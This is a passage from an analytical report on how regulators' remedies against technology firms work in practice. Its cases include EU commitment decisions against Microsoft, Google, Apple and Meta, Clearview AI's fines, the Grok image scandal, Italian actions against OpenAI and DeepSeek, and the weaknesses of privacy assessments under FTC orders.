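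Alrosa had lost its biggest customer because of a commitment it had not itself made. It sued, and in 2007 the EU's lower court annulled the Commission's decision because a milder remedy would have been enough. The Court of Justice reversed that ruling in June 2010. It held that the Commission need only check that the commitments meet its concerns and that the companies have not offered something less burdensome that would also meet them. The Commission does not have to look for milder solutions itself. A company that offers commitments knowingly accepts that it may be giving up more than the Commission could have imposed under Article 7.

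Binding commitments let the Commission obtain remedies that it might struggle to defend in court, but they risk harming outsiders. The Court of Justice set a limit in 2020, when it annulled a decision accepting commitments from the film studio Paramount. Those commitments interfered with the contractual rights of the French broadcaster Canal+, and the Commission had not properly weighed that interference.

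### A revision that has not arrived

The European Commission is revising Regulation 1/2003, but the rules described here still apply. In July 2025 its *EU antitrust procedural rules (revision)* (2025) invited comments on possible reforms, including ways to speed up decisions and make interim measures easier to use. Companies, law firms, associations and others sent 73 responses, according to Noerr's *Reform of Regulation 1/2003* (2026). The Commission planned to propose legislation in the third quarter of 2026, and its presentation to national governments, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003* (2025), projected adoption in 2027 or 2028. The Commission appears to have missed the first date, as no proposal had been published by early December 2026.

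The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a think tank, objects to lowering the thresholds for interim measures and commitments, warning that this would make it easier for the Commission to intervene wrongly. That risk is real where the Commission acts before it has fully investigated, but a five-year inquiry also has drawbacks if the market has moved on by the time it ends.

### Microsoft's browser choice screen

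Microsoft's bundling of its own programs with Windows led to one infringement decision and one commitment decision. In March 2004, under the regulation that preceded the current one, the Commission found that Microsoft had broken the law by bundling its media player and by withholding technical information from makers of rival server software. It fined the company €497 million and ordered it to sell a version of Windows without the player. Microsoft charged the same price for this version as for the full one, and hardly anyone bought it. The company was so slow to share the technical information on acceptable terms that it eventually owed a further €1.1 billion in penalties.

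The second case was about Internet Explorer. Opera, a Norwegian maker of a rival browser, complained in December 2007, and the Commission sent Microsoft its objections in January 2009. Microsoft chose to settle, and in December 2009 the Commission made Microsoft's commitments binding for five years. Microsoft had to show a screen offering a choice of browsers to European users who had Internet Explorer as their default, and let computer makers install rival browsers and turn Internet Explorer off.

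The screen appeared in March 2010, and by November people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it. This visible change to the product came sooner and reached far more people than the unwanted version of Windows. Its effect on competition is harder to establish because Internet Explorer was also losing users outside Europe, largely to Google's Chrome, so many of the people who used the screen might have switched anyway.

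The browser choice screen was missing from an updated version of Windows 7 between May 2011 and July 2012, and about 15 million users never saw it. Microsoft blamed a technical error, and had told the European Commission in December 2011 that it was complying. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports and did not notice the omission for more than a year.

In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, the first fine under Regulation 1/2003 for breaking a commitment. The fine came to about €37 for each user who was not shown the browser choice screen, but only 1 per cent of Microsoft's annual revenue, a tenth of the maximum. The Commission had opened the investigation less than eight months earlier, in July 2012. It could move quickly because Microsoft admitted the failure and it did not have to define a market or prove dominance.

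The commitments expired in December 2014 and Microsoft stopped showing the screen. In July 2015 Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, complained that the upgrade to Windows 10 was replacing users' chosen browser with Microsoft's new one. Microsoft had kept to the commitments for most of their term but seems not to have adopted the principle behind them.

### Google Shopping

In the Google case, by contrast, the Commission imposed a fine after negotiations failed. In November 2010 it began investigating whether Google's search engine favoured the company's own services. The main complaint concerned comparison shopping sites, which collect prices from many online shops. Google displayed its own comparison service with pictures at the top of its results, while rival services appeared as ordinary links, often several pages down.

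Joaquín Almunia, then the competition commissioner, tried to settle. Google made its first formal offer in April 2013 and improved it twice. Under the last version, from February 2014, Google would have shown three rivals beside its own service, and rivals would generally have bid for those places in an auction. Almunia initially considered this sufficient, but the complainants disagreed because they would have had to pay Google to appear where its own service appeared automatically. In September 2014 Almunia asked Google for more, and the talks failed.

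His successor, Margrethe Vestager, sent formal objections in April 2015. In June 2017 the Commission fined Google €2.42 billion and gave it 90 days to start treating rival comparison services the same as its own, but left Google to decide how.

Google responded with an auction in which Google Shopping, now a separate unit, bids against rival comparison services for places in the box at the top of the page. This looks much like the 2014 offer, except that Google's own service now has to bid too. Rivals replied that this changes little, because Google Shopping's payments go to another part of the same company. Google also gave retailers discounts for advertising through rival services, and some marketing agencies set up bare comparison sites to qualify for them. In November 2019 Vestager acknowledged that, although more rivals were appearing in the box, little traffic was reaching them.

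The Commission never formally found that Google had failed to comply, but it didn't declare the problem solved either. In March 2024 it opened another investigation into whether Google favoured its own services, this time under the Digital Markets Act, a newer EU law that sets rules for the largest platforms in advance. A year later it reached the preliminary view that Google was still favouring them.

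In changing how comparison sites appear in Google's results, the infringement decision achieved little more than the rejected settlement would have, and took more than three years longer. But Google appealed the decision twice and lost both times, the second time in September 2024, so the EU's highest court has now confirmed that favouring one's own service in this way can be illegal. The Digital Markets Act contains a similar rule. In November 2025 a Berlin court ordered Google to pay about €572 million to two German comparison companies that had relied on the Commission's finding, though Google said it would appeal. If the Commission had settled in 2014, those companies would have had to prove the infringement themselves, and Google would have paid no fine.

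### Apple's payment chip

The commitment decision on Apple's payment chip provides some of the clearest recent evidence of what happens after such decisions, because anyone with an iPhone can check whether a rival payment app works. For years Apple let only its own service, Apple Pay, use the iPhone chip that communicates with card terminals to make payments in shops. The Commission opened an investigation in June 2020 and sent Apple its objections in May 2022. Apple offered commitments in January 2024 and improved them after the market test, and the Commission made them binding that July.

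For ten years, Apple must let developers of rival payment apps in the European Economic Area use the chip for free. Users can make a rival app their default and open it by double-clicking the side button, as they do with Apple Pay. Apple must also accept a monitor and a procedure for settling disputes with developers.

In December 2024 Vipps, a Norwegian payment company, launched contactless payments on the iPhone without using Apple Pay. PayPal followed in Germany in 2025. Both launches depended on access that Apple had refused for years, so Apple's conduct did change. How much competition this brings will depend on whether people switch from Apple Pay, which already works for them.

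It is less certain that the commitments were the cause, because the Digital Markets Act also required Apple to open some of its hardware to rivals from March 2024, and Apple included the chip in its plans for complying. The two laws probably reinforced each other. In August 2024 Apple announced that it would open the chip to developers in the United States, Britain and several other countries, but for a fee. That only the European version is free suggests that Apple was responding to legal pressure there, and had not simply decided that openness was good business.

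### What evaluations of many remedies find

The Commission doesn't often decide such cases. According to EU Reporter's *Commission publishes findings of evaluation of EU antitrust enforcement framework* (2024), it adopted 225 enforcement decisions under the regulation between May 2004 and August 2024, or about eleven a year across the whole economy.

The European Court of Auditors' Special Report 24/2020 reviewed how the European Commission detects, selects and decides merger and antitrust cases. It found that the Commission had not assessed whether its fines deterred companies and did not regularly evaluate the results of its decisions, so the Commission had little systematic evidence of what those decisions achieved.

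The first broad evaluation of remedies, *Ex post evaluation of the implementation and effectiveness of EU antitrust remedies*, came out in February 2025. The Commission ordered it from a group that included the law firm network Grimaldi Alliance, the economic consultancy NERA and academics from the University of Leeds. According to *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies* (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, 2025), the group compiled data on 108 decisions from 2003 to 2022, excluding cartels and mergers, and examined 12 significant cases in depth. The sample included remedies imposed under Article 7 and commitments accepted under Article 9.

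Companies had not fully implemented a third of the dozen remedies, and fewer than half were fully effective, according to MLex's *Study of EU antitrust remedies highlights shortcomings, calls for bolder approach* (2025). So even full compliance did not guarantee that a remedy worked. Remedies that governed only conduct did worst. Those with a structural element, such as the transfer of a licence, did better but still had mixed results, according to Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Fixing the Fix* (2025). *Fixing the Fix* explains that a company under a conduct remedy can delay, find loopholes or follow the letter of the terms while ignoring their purpose. The study recommends making it easier to impose structural remedies and appointing monitors more often.

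With only twelve cases, the true share of remedies not fully implemented could be anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent, even if the cases were a random sample. The researchers instead chose important cases, which may be harder than usual. Wolters Kluwer's *How Effective Have EU Antitrust Remedies Been under Regulation 1/2003?* also notes that it is hard to separate the effect of the order to stop in an infringement decision from the effect of any additional remedy. A remedy can also meet its narrow objective without making the market more competitive.

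In *Commitments or prohibition?*, a 2014 Bruegel paper, Mario Mariniello reviewed the Commission's practice since 2004. He argued that it had come to favour commitments over infringement decisions in non-cartel cases, and that it had too much freedom to do so. Google Shopping supports the earlier concern that settlements leave the law unclear. Mariniello did not measure what companies did after each kind of decision, so his argument can't settle which kind changes conduct more.

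The economist Cristina Caffarra thinks that neither binding commitments nor infringement decisions have done much. Caffarra (2026), in *Modernizing European Competition Policy*, calls every EU case against the largest technology companies "a waste of time" that neither helped new entrants nor changed market structure. She argues that the companies' power comes from the infrastructure they own, and that Europe should have built its own instead of policing theirs. She has a strong case on market structure, since Google still dominates search, but her claim about entrants is too sweeping, because Vipps and PayPal now offer iPhone payments that Apple used to block.

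### Google's Privacy Sandbox

A commitment can also become pointless because the company drops the plan the commitment was meant to control. Google announced in 2020 that its Chrome browser would stop supporting third-party cookies, which let advertisers follow people from one website to another. Google would replace them with its own tools, called the Privacy Sandbox. The change might have improved privacy, but rival advertising companies depended on the cookies, and Google would still have had plenty of its own data.

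The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation in January 2021 and accepted commitments from Google in February 2022, under a British law similar to Article 9. Google agreed to limit data sharing between its own services, accept oversight by the CMA and the privacy regulator, and keep the cookies until the CMA approved their removal, according to IAPP's *UK competition regulator, Google settle on Privacy Sandbox commitments* (2022). The commitments were to last six years. Under them, the CMA would oversee the design and development of the new tools as well as their launch (CMA, 2022).

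Few other regulators have had such a role before a product reached the public, and governments might want a similar one over the release of a frontier model. The CMA's role seems to have had some effect. When Google again postponed the removal of cookies in April 2024, one reason it gave was that the CMA needed time to review the evidence.

Google gave up the plan in July 2024, when it said it would keep the cookies and ask users to choose. In April 2025 it dropped the prompt as well. Google (2025) attributed the decision to considerable changes since it had started the project. The CMA's *Investigation into Google’s ‘Privacy Sandbox’ browser changes* (2025) records that the CMA concluded its concerns no longer arose, consulted on ending the commitments, received 15 responses, and released Google on 17 October 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Competition and Markets Authority issued decision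 releasing commitments on Google’s Privacy Sandbox* (2025) reports that Google also announced it was retiring various Sandbox tools.

The CMA (2025) counts this as a success. In its view, Google's original plan could have weakened competition in online advertising, and the commitments ensured that Google did not design the tools to favour its own services. That is plausible, although the CMA is judging its own work and nobody can know what Google would have released without the commitments. Privacy campaigners could reasonably see the outcome as a loss, because the commitments never obliged Google to replace cookies, and Chrome still allows by default a form of tracking that Safari and Firefox block.

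### WhatsApp and rival AI assistants

In the first EU competition order about access for AI assistants, the Commission used interim measures under Article 8 rather than Article 7 or Article 9. Interim measures apply while an investigation continues.

Companies can connect their software to WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, through a paid business interface. Some AI companies used it to let people message their assistants, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, as they would any other contact. On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to ban general-purpose AI assistants from the interface, taking effect on 15 January 2026 for those already using it. The ban would leave Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one on WhatsApp.

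Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. The authority added the new terms to its case in November, and in December ordered Meta to suspend them during the investigation. Meta said it would appeal, but it exempted users with Italian phone numbers from the ban, then announced that it would charge AI companies to serve them. The exemption is strong evidence that the order worked, because Meta changed its practice where the order applied. The fee suggests that Meta wanted to do as little as possible to comply.

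The Commission's own case followed a similar pattern but started later. It opened an investigation in December 2025 and warned Meta in February 2026 that it might impose interim measures. By then the ban had taken effect in the rest of the EU. On 4 March Meta let the assistants back in for a fee, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). The Commission considered the fee a ban in practice, and in April it told Meta that it intended to order free access.

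Charging an AI company for each message could easily have that effect. At five cents a reply, a user who received 500 replies a month would cost the company €25, about the price of a monthly subscription to a leading assistant. Many people use such assistants for free.

On 9 June 2026 the Commission ordered Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access for AI assistants. If Meta disobeys, it faces the same maximum fine and daily charges as a company that breaks a commitment. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (Ribera, 2026) that the order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or June 2029, whichever comes first. She emphasised that Meta only had to return to its earlier practice, which required no new engineering.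 The order is also easier to check than most because the old terms are on record.

Meta said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, since OpenAI has little need for a subsidy. But Meta had given AI companies free access until it had its own assistant to promote, and the order also covers much smaller rivals. The Commission's full decision, published in October, showed that Meta had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the ban and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

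The Commission issued the order about eight months after Meta announced the ban, which was very fast by its usual standards. Google Shopping took nearly seven years from the opening of the investigation to the fine. The Commission had imposed interim measures under Regulation 1/2003 only once before, against the chip maker Broadcom in October 2019. Broadcom offered commitments in 2020, and the Commission made them binding that October, 16 months after opening the case. An interim order can therefore make a settlement more attractive, because the company can no longer profit from the disputed conduct while the case continues.

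Even so, rival assistants outside Italy faced either a ban or the fee for almost five months before the order. OpenAI and Microsoft had both announced they would withdraw their assistants from WhatsApp by the January deadline, and OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT there. The order can reopen the interface to those companies, but some of their users will have grown used to Meta AI in the meantime.

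## Companies that met both tools

Regulators don't pick at random which companies to fine, so it helps to compare different tools applied to the same company or the same kind of conduct. Clearview AI, X and the chatbot developers that Italy has pursued all allow this comparison, although the cases differed in more than the tool used.

### Clearview AI in Europe and Illinois

Clearview AI, a small New York company, copies photos of faces from websites and social media and sells a search engine for them. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to the pages they came from. The company claims to hold more than 60 billion photos, according to noyb. It sells mainly to police forces, though Walmart and Bank of America have also used the software.

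Clearview did not ask the people in the photos for permission. European authorities fined it for that under the GDPR. In Illinois, civil liberties groups sued it under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires consent before a company records the geometry of someone's face.

| Where | Tool and date | Clearview's response |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million fine and deletion order, early 2022 | Denied that EU law applied to it |
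| Illinois | Consent judgment, May 2022 | Negotiated and signed it |
| UK | £7.5 million fine and enforcement notice, May 2022 | Appealed |
| Greece | €20 million fine and deletion order, July 2022 | None |
| France | €20 million fine and deletion order, October 2022; a further €5.2 million, April 2023 | None |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine, September 2024 | Denied that EU law applied to it |

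The four EU countries' fines total €95.7 million. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by a Greek newsroom, reports that by April 2025 Clearview had paid none of this and appeared not to have deleted Europeans' data. France penalized Clearview a second time for ignoring the first decision. EDPB's *Facial recognition*, a notice on the European Data Protection Board's website, says Clearview had two months to show that it had complied, but sent nothing.

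Greece could not deliver its decision to Clearview. The foreign ministry sent the papers to the consulate in New York, but nobody from the company came to receive them. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Italy tried the same route without success and that its regulator later asked the FTC to help notify the company. Clearview has no office or assets in the EU, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. A Greek official told Solomon that the fine was meant to "name and shame" and that the authority didn't expect the money.

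Clearview has mounted a proper defence only in Britain. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction over it, but a higher tribunal largely sided with the Commissioner in October 2025 and then gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal opened a three-day hearing on 19 October 2026. Rijo (2026) explains in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* that one question is whether Clearview itself monitors the behaviour of people in the UK or only sells a tool to foreign police forces that do. Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* that Clearview also argues an order to delete data could end its business. If so, the order is a much greater threat to the company than the fine.

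#### What the Illinois court obtained

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and five other groups sued Clearview in May 2020. Clearview told the court that it had ended all its conduct in Illinois and was therefore outside the court's jurisdiction, according to DAIL's *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc*. Clearview uses a similar argument in Europe. The judge rejected the Illinois argument in August 2021, and Clearview settled nine months later.

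*Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022), a consent judgment from the Circuit Court of Cook County, bars Clearview from giving most private companies and individuals in the United States access to its database. This ban is permanent unless the law changes. Clearview also may not serve Illinois state and local agencies, including the police, for five years. It admitted nothing and paid no penalty. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, it owed $250,000 for the plaintiffs' legal costs and $50,000 to advertise a form that lets Illinois residents remove themselves from search results.

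The judgment probably changed less than the headlines suggested. The agreement refers to a time before Clearview "ceased providing or selling access" to private customers, so the company had already stopped. The groups won a guarantee that it would not start again, and Clearview lost the option of a large commercial market. Lawyers in a later class action said the ban had significantly affected what they could obtain for their clients, according to Biometric Update's *US biometric data privacy lawsuit against Clearview concludes after 5 years*.

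Other terms were weak. Clearview agreed to delete its old facial vectors, the numerical descriptions its software uses to compare faces, but the agreement let it create them again for government work. It could also keep selling to federal agencies and to police outside Illinois. Cushing and Masnick report in *clearview* that US immigration enforcement was still spending money on Clearview in July 2026. The Illinois police ban runs out in May 2027.

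#### Why Illinois succeeded where Europe failed

Clearview's customers, investors and managers were in the United States, within the court's reach, and a judge could hold the company in contempt if it broke its promise. Clearview risked little by ignoring a letter from Athens, but ignoring a court in Chicago would have endangered its remaining business.

Having assets within reach mattered less because Clearview had few. Clearview was so short of cash in the class action that the two sides agreed on a stake in the company, worth 23 per cent of its value if it were sold or listed on a stock exchange. A federal appeals court threw out that deal in July 2026 because people in states with different legal claims had not had separate representatives, according to *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement* (Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal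 Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states had objected to the deal because it would not have stopped Clearview from collecting more faces. So American claimants also had trouble getting money out of Clearview, and the American advantage was in controlling its conduct.

The demands also differed: the ACLU wanted Clearview to give up customers it no longer served, while European regulators wanted it to remove part of the database on which its whole product depends. Hoan Ton-That, then its chief executive, said this was impossible because a photo doesn't show whether someone is French. That is true of many photos. But the Illinois settlement required Clearview to filter out pictures whose location data placed them in Illinois and to block residents who sent in a photo of themselves, and it could presumably do the same for Europeans.

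Pressure outside the courtroom may also explain some of the American result. The New York Times had exposed Clearview in January 2020, and the Illinois statute allows damages of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. A million successful claimants could therefore have sought at least $1 billion, far more than the company could pay.

European authorities have since looked for people and organisations they can penalise more easily. The Dutch regulator has warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face penalties for using Clearview, and has examined whether its directors are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. According to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025), it could expose executives to jail, though the threat would matter mainly if they travelled to Europe. The largest frontier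 developers can't easily copy Clearview's defence, since they have offices and millions of paying customers in the EU. It might work for a developer that has no staff or sales in Europe and publishes its model for anyone to download.

### Grok's images of real people

Grok is built into X, so users could reply to someone's photo and ask the model to alter it. From late December 2025, many of them asked for sexualised versions of photos of real people, including children, and Grok posted the results publicly. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, reports at least 23,000 such images of children. According to internal documents cited there, the safety team at Grok's developer, xAI, had two or three people for most of 2025.

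Governments reacted within days, and they chose different tools.

| Date in 2026 | What authorities did | What X and xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India gave X 72 hours to act and report back | Over the following days removed about 3,500 posts and 600 accounts, and promised to follow Indian law |
| 9 January | British ministers discussed a possible ban on X | Limited image generation in replies on X to paying subscribers |
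| 10–11 January | Indonesia and then Malaysia blocked Grok | |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, opened an investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opened an investigation | Announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing |
| 16 January | The Philippines blocked Grok; California demanded that xAI stop | |
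| 21 January–1 February | The Philippines, Malaysia and Indonesia restored access | Promised safeguards to each government |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation | |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court prohibited such images in the Netherlands, with a penalty of €100,000 a day for disobedience | |

The company made its most important change to the product on 14 January, before any authority had imposed a penalty over the images. If the law had an effect at that stage, it was through blocks and the prospect of harsher measures. Limiting the feature to subscribers on 9 January had been a much weaker response, since anyone who paid could still use it.

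Nobody outside the company can say which pressure led it to make the change. The blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia came three or four days earlier and may have prompted it. But in the same week Britain threatened a ban, California opened its investigation, and three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores. Removal would have cut X off from new phone users almost everywhere, and Britain is probably a more valuable advertising market than Malaysia. The press was also reporting new examples every day.

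X's restriction on editing photos of real people applied worldwide and to paying users too, which is consistent with a response to either publicity or regulators. X separately said it would block the creation of images of real people in revealing clothing in places where such images are illegal. Because this second change depends on local law, the law must have had some effect.

The three blocks lasted about five days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. Each government lifted its block after receiving promises, and could threaten another block if the promises were broken. The Philippines acted after the main change, so its block can't have caused that change. People could get around the blocks with a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country. A block can still work as a bargaining tool, because the company loses ordinary users even if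 determined ones find a way in.

#### How well the changes held

The problem continued after the January announcement. In the Amsterdam case, a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse showed that Grok could still produce a sexualised video of a real person in March. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of sexual images of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website, and that guides to evading the restrictions were circulating openly. The restrictions may well have reduced the number of such images, particularly in replies on X, where strangers and the victims themselves would see them, but the safeguard that xAI had announced as general was only partial.

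The Dutch order is the strictest of these measures because it combines a prohibition with a daily penalty for noncompliance. It applies only in the Netherlands.

Investigations have been slower. Vergnolle described the European Commission's case as still open on 3 December 2026, more than ten months after it began. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the largest services must assess and reduce the risks they create, and the Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. An EU ban on AI tools for making sexual images of people without their consent took effect in the week of 3 December, and Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. Under the new ban, regulators do not have to argue about whether Grok belongs in X's risk reports.

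The Commission had already fined X €120 million in December 2025 for other breaches of the same law, including misleading blue checkmarks. In July 2026 it accepted remedies X proposed for some of those breaches (Boursorama, *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025*, 2026). X was still asking an EU court to annul the December decision, and in September the US government applied to support X's case (Cook and Chan, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, 2026). A company can evidently agree to change its conduct while contesting a fine. X seems to respond faster to a threat to its product than to a possible fine, since it gave way within a day when Ireland's regulator took it to court over training data in 2024.

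SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in its stock market listing documents, according to Clubic. That is less than 0.1 per cent of the company's value, which is more than $1 trillion.

### OpenAI and DeepSeek in Italy

Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, and its competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, have both pursued chatbot developers for telling users too little. The Garante blocked OpenAI's chatbot and later fined the company. The AGCM accepted commitments from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer.

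On 30 March 2023 the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT in Italy. The authority then listed its demands. OpenAI restored access on 28 April, after it had explained more clearly how it used personal data for training, given Europeans a form to object, and started asking Italian users to confirm their age. The age question is the best evidence of the Garante's influence because OpenAI added it specifically for Italy.

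In December 2024, almost 20 months later, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and without properly informing people, had failed to report a data breach and lacked a proper age check. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned. A Rome court suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later.

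The block therefore produced changes within a month. The fine came after those changes, and the court annulled it 15 months later. The fine may still have served as a warning to other developers in the meantime, but the annulment will have weakened that warning, and it gives the next company that the Garante fines a reason to appeal.

OpenAI had good reason to settle the Italian dispute in 2023 before other countries copied the block. Regulators in France, Germany and Spain were asking questions too, and in April the European Data Protection Board set up a task force on ChatGPT. Italian revenue alone can't explain why OpenAI cooperated, if the company's own figure is right, because it could have left the country at almost no immediate cost.

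When the Garante asked DeepSeek about its data practices in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, much as Clearview had. The Garante ordered a block. In June the AGCM opened a separate case on whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its model can produce false statements (hallucinations). The site carried a short notice in English saying its answers were AI-generated and for reference only.

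This time DeepSeek negotiated. The AGCM closed the case around the turn of the year by making its commitments binding, without finding an infringement. DeepSeek promised:

- a permanent warning in Italian beneath the chat window
- Italian versions of its terms and warnings
- technical work to reduce false answers
- training for its staff in Italian consumer law

It had 120 days to report what it had done and could be fined up to €10 million for a breach. Later in 2026 the AGCM accepted commitments on the same subject from the French developer Mistral and from the company behind Nova AI, an app that gives access to several chatbots.

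Anyone in Italy can check the warning by opening the site. The promise to reduce false answers is much harder to verify, because DeepSeek named no error rate and would have improved its models anyway to compete. DeepSeek also wrote the report to the authority itself. So the commitments are good evidence that DeepSeek agreed to change what it tells Italians, but not that its model became more accurate.

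DeepSeek may have accepted the AGCM's terms because they were easy to meet. Translating a warning takes little work, whereas satisfying the Garante could have meant changing where it stores data or what it trains on. DeepSeek may also have concluded from the earlier block that Italian authorities would act, or it may have wanted to repair its reputation in Europe. OpenAI faced accusations about how it had built its model, which a website notice could not have resolved.

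## Who checks that a promise is kept

DeepSeek itself reported to the Italian authority on how it had carried out its commitments. Many undertakings rely on such reports, which cost the regulator almost nothing. But a company's report reveals a breach only if the company notices and admits it, so regulators also look for others to check compliance.

| Who checks | Who pays | Who chooses them | What they can see | Who receives the findings |
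|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | The company | The company | Everything, if it looks | The regulator |
| Outside assessor under an FTC order | The company | The company, sometimes with the FTC's approval | Mostly what the company shows them | The company and the FTC; the public may get a redacted copy |
| Monitoring trustee in the EU | The company | The company proposes, the European Commission approves | Staff and records relevant to the commitments | The Commission |
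| Court-appointed monitor in the US | Usually the company | The court | Whatever the court's order covers | The court and the parties |
| Rivals and users | They do | Nobody | The public product | The regulator, as a complaint |
| Whistleblowers | Often they do, with their careers | Nobody | Whatever their job exposes them to | A manager, a regulator or the press |
| The regulator's own inspectors | The public | The regulator | Whatever the law lets them demand | The regulator |

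### Ways of finding a breach

A company's report can be wrong even if it is honest. Microsoft assured the European Commission that it was complying while millions of Windows users were not getting the browser choice screen. Regulators can discourage carelessness by holding a named person responsible, as the FTC did when it made Mark Zuckerberg certify Facebook's privacy programme every quarter.

A monitoring trustee takes instructions from the Commission even though the company pays the trustee. Trustees who want more of this work have some reason to please companies, but they also need the Commission to approve them next time. The auditor in Meta's 2026 settlement, who works with a committee of attorneys general, is in a similar position.

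Rivals and users can check compliance at no cost to the regulator, and rivals often understand the product better than the regulator's staff do. The FTC's 2011 case against Facebook followed complaints from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, and its allies. The chronology in EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* dates the first complaint to December 2009, almost two years before the settlement. After the order took effect, many more complaints led to no charges for years. So complaints help only if the regulator has the staff and the will to follow them up.

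Employees can see what outsiders can't. An OpenAI policy forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns and confirms their right to go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. The company also has an anonymous reporting line, though its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations. AIWI, which advises people inside AI companies, cites research by Kohn and others in which more than 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involved internal whistleblowers. Most employees probably try their manager first, so this figure doesn't prove that reporting internally is riskier than going to a regulator.

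A regulator that inspects companies itself avoids most of these conflicts of interest, but inspection takes staff time. The regulator can do some of the work without visiting the company. California's attorney general has sent OpenAI subpoenas, and the FTC's orders against Google and Facebook required the companies to answer its questions within ten days. Gray (2018) points out in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* that the FTC could have used this power to assess either company itself. Ireland's data protection regulator did its own examination of Facebook in 2011 and 2012, and required 45 specific changes.

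### How Facebook passed its privacy assessments

The FTC relied mainly on the outside assessors that its 2012 Facebook order required. David Vladeck, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau when Facebook settled, expected auditors to "come in and make sure" that Facebook and Google were keeping their promises.

Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to assess its privacy programme. According to IAPP, the first assessment reviewed written policies and samples of data and found that the programme met or exceeded the order's requirements. PwC's 2017 assessment was also favourable. Facebook already knew by then that Cambridge Analytica had misused its users' data, according to Wccftech's *FTC and PwC’s 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook*, though it was unclear whether it had told PwC. Courthouse News observed that the favourable result appeared to support Facebook's later claim to have strengthened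 its protections around third-party apps.

Megan Gray, a lawyer and fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, traced the failure to the kind of assessment the companies chose. In an "attestation", management describes its own privacy programme and selects the criteria for judging it. The assessor then looks for evidence that the programme exists and works as described. To illustrate the weakness, Gray compares an assessor, who checks whether a company has a strong password policy, with an auditor, who tries to create an account with a weak password.

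Google's assessment under its FTC order shows how little checking could involve. It made seven points, including that Google had a written privacy programme, employed people to work on it and adjusted it when the business changed. The public version was 22 pages long and covered everything from email to YouTube. The assessment period included the Safari tracking for which the FTC fined Google, but the public version did not mention the tracking.

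The Cambridge Analytica data left Facebook through an outside app, so an assessor would have had to trace where the data went to find the problem. Gray saw no sign in the public assessments that either company had mapped where personal information went. She also observed that FTC privacy cases mostly arise from things a company overlooked or explained badly, and an assessor who starts from management's description will rarely find those.

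Gray worked from heavily redacted copies, and the contracts between the companies and their assessors were secret. PwC may therefore have tested more than she could see, but any extra tests produced no warning.

The order's wording was also a problem, because even a better assessor who discovered all the facts might not have known whether they amounted to a breach. Facebook had let device makers such as Apple, Amazon and Samsung retrieve information about users' friends, including friends who thought they had blocked such sharing. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* reports that Facebook considered this lawful because the order exempted "service providers".

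A favourable assessment can make enforcement harder. When the FTC took action against the identity protection company LifeLock in 2015, Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented, arguing that the agency should not fault data security that an outside assessor had approved.

### What the 2019 order changed

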